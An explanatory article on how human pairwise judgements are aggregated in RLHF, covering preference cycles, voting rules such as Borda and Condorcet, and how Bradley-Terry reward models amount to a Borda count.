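# Preference cycles and the choice of aggregation rule in human feedback for AI training

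## How human judgements become a ranking, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Usually, a person makes a pairwise comparison, picking the better of two outputs for the same prompt, such as two answers to one question. Developers collect many thousands of comparisons, fit a model that gives every output a score, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. Public leaderboards use the same kind of judgement to rank finished models. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the origins of these methods to economics, philosophy and control theory. Social choice theory, the part of economics that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is directly relevant to RLHF.

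People disagree about which output is better, so a ranking built from many people's comparisons has to reconcile conflicting judgements. This can fail in two ways. The judgements may form a cycle, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no ranking of the three fits. Even without a cycle, two reasonable methods of combining the same judgements may rank different outputs first.

### How developers collect comparisons

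*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard steps, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of its GPT-3 language model. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs. The researchers then split each ranking into all the pairs it implies, so four outputs give six pairs and nine give 36. This gathers comparisons quickly, but all 36 pairs come from a single ranking by one person. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model they were fitting overfitted after a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking carry much of the same information. They fixed this by keeping each prompt's pairs together during training.

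Most of those comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, because of cost. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so on roughly one pair in four a different contractor would have given the opposite label. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't record these disagreements. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests that collecting several labels per example could help show where contractors disagree.

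Leaderboards usually collect judgements on one pair of answers at a time. On Chatbot Arena (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The designers asked for comparisons rather than absolute marks because they thought a large crowd was unlikely to apply one marking scheme consistently. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models. The site ranks whole models, and each vote concerns a different prompt.

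### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is a model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward. Developers fit it to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the larger A's lead, the closer the probability comes to one. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the formula makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. Chatbot Arena applies the same formula to its votes, with one score for each AI model in place of one for each output, and sorts the models by score. (The site had earlier used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, and changed because Bradley–Terry scores are better statistical estimates.)

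The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste among the things a reward compresses into one number, along with the annotator's culture and the interface on the screen. The same number also has to represent everyone's preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable when two people disagree because one of them misread the question. But if one wants a blunt answer and the other a gentle one, there is no shared truth to recover, and the fitted score is a compromise between them.

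Training can then magnify small errors in the score. The developer trains the AI model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the odds of output A over output B by $e^{\beta(r_A - r_B)}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the outputs' rewards and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. With $\beta$ at 30, a lead of 0.1 multiplies A's odds by about 20. An output with a slightly higher reward, for whatever reason, can therefore become almost the only one the model produces.

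### Individual cycles and majority cycles

An individual cycle, also called a circular triad in the psychological literature, occurs when one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Carelessness can produce one, since a single slip on a close pair may be enough, but so can a sensible way of choosing. Suppose an annotator cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever of two answers is better on at least two of these. If the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on brevity, her choices will form a cycle every time, even though she makes no mistake by her own standard.

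A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, needs no such person. Replace the three criteria with three annotators, each perfectly consistent:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Three annotators compare outputs A, B and C. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever output the developer picks, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two, and these annotators' preferences don't produce one.

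The three groups need not be equal in size for the cycle to appear. If shares $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ of a population hold the three rankings above, a majority prefers A to B whenever $\alpha_2$ is below one half, because only the people with the ranking B, C, A disagree. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so majority preferences form a cycle whenever every share is below one half. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this case to compare training methods. The example does depend on people holding only these three rankings and none of the other three possible ones. Whether real annotators differ in this pattern is an empirical question.

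The way developers collect judgements limits which preference cycles a researcher can detect. An individual cycle can appear only if the same person judges all three pairs separately. When a contractor ranks a whole set of outputs, as for InstructGPT, the pairs taken from that ranking are always consistent, even if the contractor's preferences were not. To find a majority cycle, a researcher needs several people's judgements on the same three outputs, which a dataset with one label per pair doesn't contain. Chatbot Arena has many votes on each pair of models, so a cycle among models could show up in its table of win rates. But the people who voted on models A and B are mostly different from those who voted on B and C, and they asked different questions, so the cycle could come from the mix of prompts as easily as from the voters' tastes.

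### Five aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's judgements into a single winner or ranking. Five rules cover most of the comparisons researchers have made.

Plurality counts only first places. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. With three options, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place zero. The Copeland rule compares every pair of options by majority vote and ranks each option by its wins minus its losses, so a narrow win counts as much as a unanimous one.

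Of all possible rankings, the Kemeny rule chooses the one that disagrees with the fewest individual pairwise judgements. Ranked pairs, also known as Tideman's method, accepts majority results in order from most to least lopsided, skipping any that would close a cycle with those already accepted. If there is a Condorcet winner, Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs all put it first, but plurality and Borda may not.

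If three of five annotators rank the outputs A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. The majority order is A, B, C, with no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner.

| Rule | Tally | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places: A 3, B 2, C 0 | A, B, C |
| Borda | Points: A 6, B 7, C 2 | B, A, C |
| Copeland | Contests won minus lost: A 2, B 0, C −2 | A, B, C |
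| Kemeny | 4 disagreements for A, B, C; 5 for B, A, C; more for any other order | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts B over C (5–0), then A over B and A over C (3–2 each) | A, B, C |

Four rules choose A, and Borda chooses B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) presents the same ballots as a vote on colours. It uses them to criticise current practice, because a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all the comparisons also puts B first.

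The rules split because Borda counts the votes an option wins across all its contests. A gets 3 votes against B and 3 against C, for a total of 6. B gets only 2 against A but all 5 against C, for a total of 7. Without C, A beats B by 3 to 2 and wins under every rule. Whether Borda ranks A or B first therefore depends on the presence of C, an output that nobody ranks first and everybody ranks below B.

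This is a known weakness in elections, but there the list of candidates is at least public and fixed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing work by Dai and Fleisig, notes that in RLHF the possible outputs form a vast space and the model that generates them changes during data collection. Whether C is among the options therefore depends on what the model produced at the time.

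With only five annotators, one person can change the winner under the rules that follow the majority. If one of the three people who rank A first switches to B, C, A, then B beats both rivals and wins under all five rules. This changes the result under four of them. Borda's winner stays the same, although a different switch could have changed it too.

Larger groups can produce a wider split, in which three respectable rules pick three different winners, again without a cycle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates: three voters choose A, B, C, D; five choose A, C, B, D; seven choose B, D, C, A; and six choose C, B, D, A. A wins under plurality rule with eight first places, although 13 of the 21 voters rank it last. B has the most Borda points, with 44 against 38 for C. C beats every rival in a majority vote, though it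 beats B by just 11 to 10.

Cycles can occur with or without disagreement between rules. In the three-annotator cycle, the rules tie all three outputs because each has one first place, three Borda points, and one win and one loss, so any choice among them is arbitrary. Now suppose eleven annotators hold the same three rankings in unequal numbers, with five for A, B, C, four for B, C, A and two for C, A, B. The majority preferences still form a cycle, but Borda ranks B first, by 13 points to A's 12, while Kemeny and ranked pairs put A first and Copeland gives a tie. Cycles and disagreement between rules therefore need to be measured separately, since the number of cycles is a poor guide to how much the choice of rule matters, and agreement between rules does not prove that cycles are absent.

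### Why each question matters

Cycles matter because scores cannot represent them. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, however much data went into the scores. When the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to every comparison from the three-annotator cycle, it gives all three outputs the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, although the annotators split two to one. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether the annotators had firm opinions or did not care.

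Missing pairs make the problem worse. If the dataset contains only the A–B and B–C comparisons, the fit puts A first and predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, although two of the three annotators prefer C. If it contains only the B–C and C–A comparisons, the fit puts B first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* stresses this dependence on which pairs the developer happened to sample as a limitation. Even with complete data, Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect randomness in training to give one of the three a slightly higher reward, which further training can turn into a strong preference that nobody expressed. They argue that the model should vary its output in such cases, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) likewise holds that always giving the same answer cannot reflect a lack of consensus. A single score loses little by ignoring cycles if they are rare among real annotators,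 but if they are common, a better method of fitting the score will not remove the problem, because it comes from using a single score.

The choice of rule determines whose preferences count. If output A wins, three of the five annotators get their first choice and two get their last. If B wins, the majority gets its second choice and no one gets their last. Supporters of A can argue that three outnumber two, while supporters of B can argue that mildly disappointing three people is fair if it spares two the output they like least. But a ranking does not show how strongly anyone feels, and the three may care more. The dispute goes back to Borda and Condorcet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as unsettled, with present-day theorists on both sides. Felsenthal compared 17 voting procedures and judged Copeland and Kemeny the most desirable for electing a single candidate.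 Every procedure has defects, and this is one scholar's weighing of them.

Developers choose a reward model's loss function, the quantity that fitting minimises, for statistical or practical reasons, and they seldom present this as choosing a voting rule. But according to *Differential Voting* (2026), different loss functions for preference data put different voting rules into effect. The InstructGPT researchers raised the same issue in practical terms, warning that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target, and that for text which mainly affects a minority group, it might be better to give more weight to annotators from that group. To act on this warning, a developer needs to know who the annotators were and how the fitting combined their judgements.

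## How often cycles appear by chance when few people judge

Annotators who rank outputs at random will sometimes produce a majority cycle, so a count of cycles means little without knowing how many to expect by chance. The usual comparison is the random-ranking baseline, the rate of majority cycles expected if every annotator picked a ranking at random, an assumption social choice theorists call "impartial culture". This assumption is unrealistic for voters and annotators, but it gives exact rates that are easy to calculate for a few people.

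### Three annotators and three outputs

Three outputs have six possible rankings, so three annotators can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 sets of rankings, all equally likely under the assumption. We can count the cyclic ones by treating each ranking as the answers to three questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) uses the same method with plus and minus signs. Each ranking gives a different set of answers, and none gives three yeses or three noes, because only a person with cyclic preferences could answer that way.

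For the majority to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each question needs at least two yeses, or six in total. Each annotator can give at most two, so all three must answer yes exactly twice, and their three noes must fall on different questions. Only the three rankings in Condorcet's example fit, one for each annotator, and they can be assigned in six ways. The cycle in the opposite direction gives another six, so 12 of the 216 sets are cyclic, which is one in 18, or 5.6%.

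By the same argument, four annotators can never produce a cycle of strict majorities among three outputs. A majority of four is three, so a cycle would need nine yeses, and four annotators can give only eight. They often tie, however, and breaking ties at random can create cycles that no majority supports. An odd number of annotators avoids this problem.

### Larger pools and more outputs

From the late 1960s Garman and Kamien, Niemi and Weisberg, Gehrlein and Fishburn, and others calculated how often random rankings produce a Condorcet winner. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects their results. Subtracting them from one gives the chance that there is no winner:

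| Annotators | 3 outputs | 4 outputs | 5 outputs | 7 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 29.6% |
| 9 | 7.8% | 15.6% | 22.4% | 33.0% |
| 15 | 8.2% | 16.4% | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Unlimited | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 36.9% |

Adding outputs raises the rate much more than adding annotators does. With three outputs, having no winner is the same as having a cycle. With four or more, one output may beat all the others while three of the losers form a cycle, so the table understates how often cycles occur.

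With three annotators and four outputs, a cycle can occur even when one output beats the other three. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, which has a 1/18 chance of happening. The fourth output, D, can take any of four places in each annotator's ranking, which gives 64 combinations, and D beats all three in 17 of them. Any of the four outputs could be the winner, so the chance of a winner with a cycle below it is 4 × 1/18 × 17/64, or 5.9%. Adding the 11.1% chance of no winner gives a 17.0% chance of any cycle. A baseline therefore has to match the number of annotators, the number of outputs and the definition of a cycle. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, uses a baseline of 0.211, nearly four times the figure for three annotators and three outputs.

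All these rates are lower than one might expect. Three majority votes can come out in eight ways, two of them cyclic, so a cycle would appear a quarter of the time if each vote were a separate coin flip. As Harrison-Trainor explains, the rate is lower because each person's ranking is consistent. Someone who puts A above B is more likely than not to put A above C as well, and some of that consistency carries over to the majority. With three outputs and an unlimited number of annotators, the cycle rate is

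$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 8.8\%$$

The first term is the coin-flip rate, and the second is the reduction from consistent rankings, which disappears when the votes are very close. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that when every contest in a random election is nearly tied, the chance of a cycle rises to its highest possible level, which is a quarter for three options. A researcher who selects close contests to study will find more cycles for that reason alone.

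### When different people judge each pair

The baseline assumes that the same annotators rank all the outputs. If a developer sends each pair to different people, those who compare A with B don't also compare B with C, so their individual consistency no longer lowers the cycle rate.

Suppose a majority of the population prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so that there is a true order and no cycle. Let $q$ be the chance that most of the judges sampled for a pair agree with the population's majority, and assume that it is the same for all three pairs. The sampled votes form a cycle if they are right on A–B and B–C but wrong on A–C, or if they are wrong on the first two and right on the last:

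$$q^2(1-q) + (1-q)^2q = q(1-q)$$

If 55% of the population supports the majority view on every pair, and three people judge each pair, then $q = 0.55^3 + 3 \times 0.55^2 \times 0.45$, or about 57%. The cycle rate is then 24%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce, even though the population has no cycle.

A population with a real cycle gives almost the same result. If 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A, the sampled votes form a cycle when they match the population's majority on all three pairs or on none. The probability of this is $q^3 + (1-q)^3$, where $q$ is the probability of a match on any one pair.

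| Judges per pair | Chance of a correct majority ($q$) | Cycle rate, true order | Cycle rate, coin flips | Cycle rate, real cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| 3 | 57% | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| 9 | 62% | 24% | 25% | 29% |
| 101 | 84% | 13% | 25% | 60% |

With three judges per pair, a researcher counting cycles would need more than 20,000 independent triples of outputs to tell the true order from coin flips, even knowing that the support was exactly 55%. With nine judges, the difference in cycle rates is still small. A raw count of cycles therefore cannot separate noise from real cycles when opinion is this evenly divided and each pair has only a few judges.

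Assuming equal margins tends to overstate the cycle rate when the population has a true order, because the best output usually beats the worst by more than it beats the middle one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 55% prefer A to B and 55% prefer B to C, then 60% prefer A to C. Using 60% for that pair barely lowers the cycle rate for three judges, to 23%, but lowers it from 13% to 4% for 101 judges.

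Stronger agreement also reduces the cycle rate, though perhaps less than one would hope. With one judge per pair and equal margins, the cycle rate is half the rate at which two judges disagree. The contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT disagreed about 27% of the time. If people with that level of disagreement each judged a single pair, about 13.5% of triples would form cycles even if the population had a true order. Three judges per pair would lower this to 6.5%. Both figures exceed the random-ranking baseline of 5.6%, so a researcher who used that baseline for such data could wrongly conclude that fairly good annotators produce more cycles than chance. The right baseline here is the coin-flip rate of 25%.

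### Which divisions of opinion produce cycles

Disagreement among annotators does not by itself produce cycles. Suppose a population consists of two camps of unequal size, and everyone within a camp holds the same ranking. The larger camp wins every pairwise vote, so the majority order is its ranking, however sharply the camps differ and however many outputs they rank. Small pools with an odd number of annotators from these camps also produce no cycles, because one camp always has the majority.

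Three camps do produce a cycle if they hold the rotated rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and no camp has half the population. Real populations may hold all six rankings, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the exact condition for that case: each of the three majorities in the cycle must exceed one half. A simpler requirement follows. Let $R$ be the share of people who hold one of the three rotated rankings. Each of them supports two of the majorities in the cycle, and everyone else supports one. The three majorities must add up to more than 3/2, so

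$$2R + (1 - R) > \tfrac{3}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad R > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A cycle therefore requires more than half the population to hold rankings from the same rotated set, with each of the three rankings held by some people but fewer than half. When Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among the six rankings, about 6% produced cycles. This matches the exact limit of 1/16 in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012), which treats every such division as equally likely.

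Many ordinary kinds of disagreement cannot produce a cycle. In a rotated set, each output comes last in exactly one ranking. If nobody ranks a particular output last, at least one ranking in each rotated set has no supporters, and a cycle is impossible. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer are equally good, and each reader prefers answers closer to their own ideal length. Some readers will rank the short answer last and others the long one, but none will rank the medium one last. People can therefore disagree completely about length without creating a cycle. They may create one if they also weigh accuracy and clarity differently.

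Small pools reproduce these patterns only roughly. The table compares annotators who rank three outputs at random with annotators sampled independently from two camps or from three equal camps with rotated rankings:

| Annotators | Two camps | Random rankings | Three equal rotated camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 5.6% | 22% |
| 5 | 0% | 6.9% | 37% |
| 9 | 0% | 7.8% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 8.8% | 100% |

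When three independently sampled annotators rank three options, their majority preferences form a cycle at most about 22% of the time, however opinion is divided in the population. Most pools of three therefore have no cycle even when the population has one. A pool can also have a cycle when the population has none. If three rankings that together form a cycle are held by 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, the population has a cycle and so do 21% of pools of three. If the shares are 55%, 25% and 20%, the population has no cycle, but 16.5% of pools do.

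*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) reports that Garman and Kamien called a distribution of rankings "similar" if a large group is more likely to have a Condorcet winner than under random ranking, and "antagonistic" if it is less likely. A distribution with a weak shared order is similar in this sense. If each annotator has a 50% chance of following a common ranking and otherwise ranks at random, the cycle rate for three annotators and three outputs is 2.8%, half the rate under random ranking.

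*TASTE* uses this contrast to interpret its data. It argues that factions push the cycle rate above the random-ranking baseline and that a weak shared order pushes it below. All its observed rates are at or below the baseline, which is partly why it rules out factions among its designers. This reasoning works for factions with rotated rankings, but it cannot exclude a simple split in taste, because two opposed camps produce no cycles.

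### Cycles among very many outputs

A language model can produce an enormous number of answers to one prompt. Liu and colleagues prove that a majority cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain as their number grows, and they present this as an impossibility result for reward models. They first show that cycles are the only obstacle, since without one some set of scores puts every pair in the majority's order. Then, for $m$ annotators and $n$ outputs, with both at least three, they prove that

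$$\Pr(\text{majority cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The theorem assumes that each annotator has a strict ranking of all the outputs and arrives at it independently of the other annotators. In the first version every ranking is equally likely. The second uses the Luce model, which gives each output a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from what remains, and so on. The weights must stay between fixed limits as outputs are added.

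The proof divides the outputs into separate groups of three. With three annotators and random rankings, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance of at least one cycle is no less than

$$1 - \left(\frac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$$

where the exponent is the number of complete groups. This guarantees a cycle more than half the time once there are 39 outputs, and 95% of the time at 159. Developers who collect comparisons work with far fewer. Two outputs cannot form a cycle. For three, six and nine outputs the guarantee is 5.6%, 10.8% and 15.8%. The true rates are higher for anything above three outputs, because the proof ignores groups that overlap: eight outputs already lack a Condorcet winner 27% of the time. Even so, a winner exists in the other 73% of cases. The guarantee for four annotators is much weaker, at less than 0.1%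 for nine outputs.

The chance of a Condorcet winner falls slowly as outputs are added. Sauermann found the exact rate for an odd number of annotators who rank at random. With three annotators, the chance falls in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of outputs, so halving it takes about four times as many outputs. With nine annotators, it falls in proportion to $n^{-4/5}$. Liu and colleagues extend these rates to the Luce model, apart from logarithmic factors, and check them in simulations with 100 to 400 outputs, far more than the four to nine that a contractor ranked for InstructGPT.

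Unequal weights weaken the guarantee further. If the largest weight is four times the smallest, the guaranteed minimum rate at which three annotators form a cycle on a given group of three outputs is only about 1 in 885,000. This bound is very loose, as the actual rate for outputs with weights of 4, 2 and 1 is 2.5%. That rate is still less than half the random-ranking baseline.

The assumption of independence matters more than the loose bounds. If two of three annotators hold the same ranking, that ranking is the majority order, and there can be no cycle, however many outputs they compare. Liu and colleagues consider annotators who depart from the Luce model and may influence one another, but their result for this case concerns Condorcet winners. It allows one such annotator among five and three among nine, but none among three. Shared tastes can also prevent cycles when no two people agree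 exactly. If a thousand answers differ only in length, and every reader prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, no three answers can form a cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three outputs, so the whole set has none.

Correlation between annotators can also make cycles more common. If a developer recruits one person from each of three camps with rotated rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB), every pool has a cycle. The theorem cannot predict how often cycles will occur among annotators who share a culture or instructions, because it does not account for correlation between their opinions.

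Even where the assumptions hold, one cycle among a thousand outputs is a small failure for a score. If three annotators rank outputs at random, 5.6% of all groups of three outputs form cycles on average, regardless of the number of outputs. A cycle may also involve only poor outputs. Liu and colleagues show that outputs always divide into tiers, with every output in a higher tier beating every output in a lower one, so a cycle in a low tier does not affect which output is best.

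By a lemma in the theorem's proof, an annotator in the Luce model ranks output A above output B with probability $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)$, where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the outputs' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a reward model can represent the choice probabilities in the wider population exactly. The cycles come from the small number of people sampled, which limits what the theorem implies about reward models. If the developer wants to satisfy only the sampled annotators, the cycles are real and no score can remove them. If the annotators stand in for a much larger group of users, a big enough sample would make the cycles among any fixed set of outputs with unequal weights disappear.

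## Which voting rule a reward model applies

Real judgements rarely match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but fitting the formula to them still produces a ranking. When annotators compare every pair of outputs equally often, that ranking is the Borda order, whether or not the developer meant to use a voting rule.

### Why scores follow total wins

Suppose annotators make $N$ comparisons of every pair, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times they prefer output $i$ to output $j$. Fitting finds the scores that maximise the log-likelihood

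$$\sum_{i \neq j} n_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation per output:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij} = N \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that output $i$ won, and the right side is the number the scores predict it would win. The fit therefore matches each output's total wins, but not necessarily its wins against any particular rival.

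Suppose A has a higher score than B. The formula predicts that A beats B more than half the time, and that A does better than B against every other output. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total. By the same argument, outputs with equal scores have equal totals, so ordering outputs by score gives the same result as ordering them by total wins. When annotators rank all the outputs, these wins are the Borda points.

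Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and credit Bradley and Terry, and separately Ford, with rediscovering it later. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for annotators who differ in "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the standard she applied or a momentary lapse. The fitted scores rank outputs by their average probability of beating the other outputs, with each probability averaged over the hidden context.

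The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of outputs, and a reward model that can give each output any score. When no finite scores fit best, the theorem also requires a small penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, the score of an output that won every comparison would grow without limit.

In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that fitted scores stayed close to the Borda counts and differed from the outputs' average value. They also trained language-model reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful,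 or "jailbroken", answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the jailbroken answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the model trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%. This fits the theorem, but almost any way of averaging the two standards would also give a rate between the other two.

### A worked example

Of the five annotators from earlier, three rank the outputs A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score to zero. Solving the equations then gives B a score of about 0.31 and C a score of about −1.24.

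| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of the annotators prefer B. Its prediction is wrong for every pair, but the percentages for each output still add up to the correct total. A's two percentages, for example, add up to 120 in both columns. B's unanimous wins over C raise its score enough to put it above A, because the model scores all three outputs on a single scale.

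### The effect of which pairs annotators compare

The result changes if the annotators never compare B with C. A beats each of the other two by 3 to 2, so the fitted model ranks A first and scores B and C equally, about 0.41 below A. It therefore predicts an even split between B and C, although all five annotators prefer B to C.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar explain why in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). The fit minimises the average gap between the recorded and predicted splits for each pair, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The average weights each pair by how often annotators compared it, so a rare pair has little weight and a missing pair has none. In the five-annotator example, A and B tie when the B–C pair gets a third as many comparisons as each of the other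 pairs, and A leads when it gets fewer.

How often each pair comes up depends partly on what the AI model tends to write. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which both outputs in a comparison are independent draws from the same distribution. The scores then order outputs by their chance of beating a random draw. A does 10 percentage points better than B against a draw of A or B, counting a comparison of an output with itself as a tie. B does 40 points better than A against a draw of C. A therefore comes first if C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and B does if C makes up more. If the developer switches to a stronger model that seldom writes C, the winner can change from B to A even if the annotators' opinions stay the same.

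Paraphrases have a similar effect. Suppose the model writes A, B, C and three rewordings of A, all equally often, and annotators are indifferent between A and its rewordings. C is now only one output in six, so A and its rewordings come first. Rewordings of C would help B instead. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and others that adding near-copies can substantially change Bradley–Terry rewards. The proposed remedy is to give less weight to outputs that have many close neighbours. This requires a measure of similarity, so the developer still has to decide when two answers count as the same.

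### How training treats ties and small leads

The three outputs in a perfect three-annotator cycle get equal scores. In the idealised training formula, equal scores leave the odds between outputs unchanged. If the model wrote A eight times as often as B before training, it still does afterwards, although the annotators did not choose that ratio.

Exact ties are unlikely in practice. Suppose each of the three rotated rankings has the support of a third of a large population, and 100 independently sampled people judge each pair. Chance will typically separate two of the fitted scores by about 0.15. With $\beta$ at 30, the value used earlier, training on these scores changes the odds a hundredfold. With 1,000 judges per pair, the typical gap falls to about 0.05, and the odds change by a factor of about four. More data therefore reduces the problem Maura-Rivero and colleagues raised, that training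 amplifies an accidental lead.

In the five-annotator example, B's lead over A comes from the fitting method, so more data cannot remove it. Even with $\beta$ at only 10, training multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21. A model that initially wrote the two equally often would choose B over A about 95% of the time, although 60% of the annotators prefer A.

### The critics' case

Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that B should not win when a majority of annotators put A first. This is a stronger objection than saying that the rule can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner need not be anyone's first choice. They also object that reward learning violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. In the five-annotator example, the order of A and B depends on whether C is included.

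The second objection applies to other rules too. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite, implies that with three or more options, any rule that always produces a ranking and respects unanimous preferences must either violate independence or let one person dictate the result. But rules violate independence in different situations. When there is a Condorcet winner, adding an output that it beats can change the winner under Borda but not under Copeland, Kemeny or ranked pairs.

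The Borda theorem assumes a separate, unrestricted score for every output, but a real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can then fail more seriously, by ranking an output below one that every annotator considers worse, even when all pairs get the same number of comparisons. This could not happen with a free score for each output, because the unanimously preferred output would have more total wins.

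Their construction is easier to follow with concrete features. Suppose a reward model scores answers on detail and accuracy:

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |

Sixty percent of annotators like detail, care even more about accuracy, and rank the answers P, Q, R. The rest dislike detail, ignore accuracy, and rank them R, Q, P. Because the two rankings are mirror images, the best-fitting reward model spaces the three scores evenly. P has one more unit of detail than Q, and Q has one more unit of both detail and accuracy than R, so the spacing can be even only if the model gives accuracy no weight.

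An extended version of the example adds a near-copy of each answer with very slightly less detail, and R's copy is also slightly more accurate. Everyone prefers R's copy to R, the majority for its accuracy and the minority for its brevity. The fitted model still rewards detail and gives accuracy almost no weight, so it ranks R above R's copy.

The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. In this case only the weights are learned, whereas real reward models usually learn their features too. Halpern and colleagues report, however, that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim to outperform existing training methods.

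They also examined two remedies. The first replaces each pair's votes with the majority result before fitting. This recovers the majority order whenever that order has no cycles and a weighted sum can express it. But the unanimity problem remains, and they prove that it affects every rule for weighted-sum rewards that uses only the winner of each majority vote. The second remedy is a version of Copeland that fills the ranking from the top, choosing at each step the highest-scoring output that the reward model can place there. It never ranks an output above one that everyone prefers to it.

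### Does one label per pair solve the problem?

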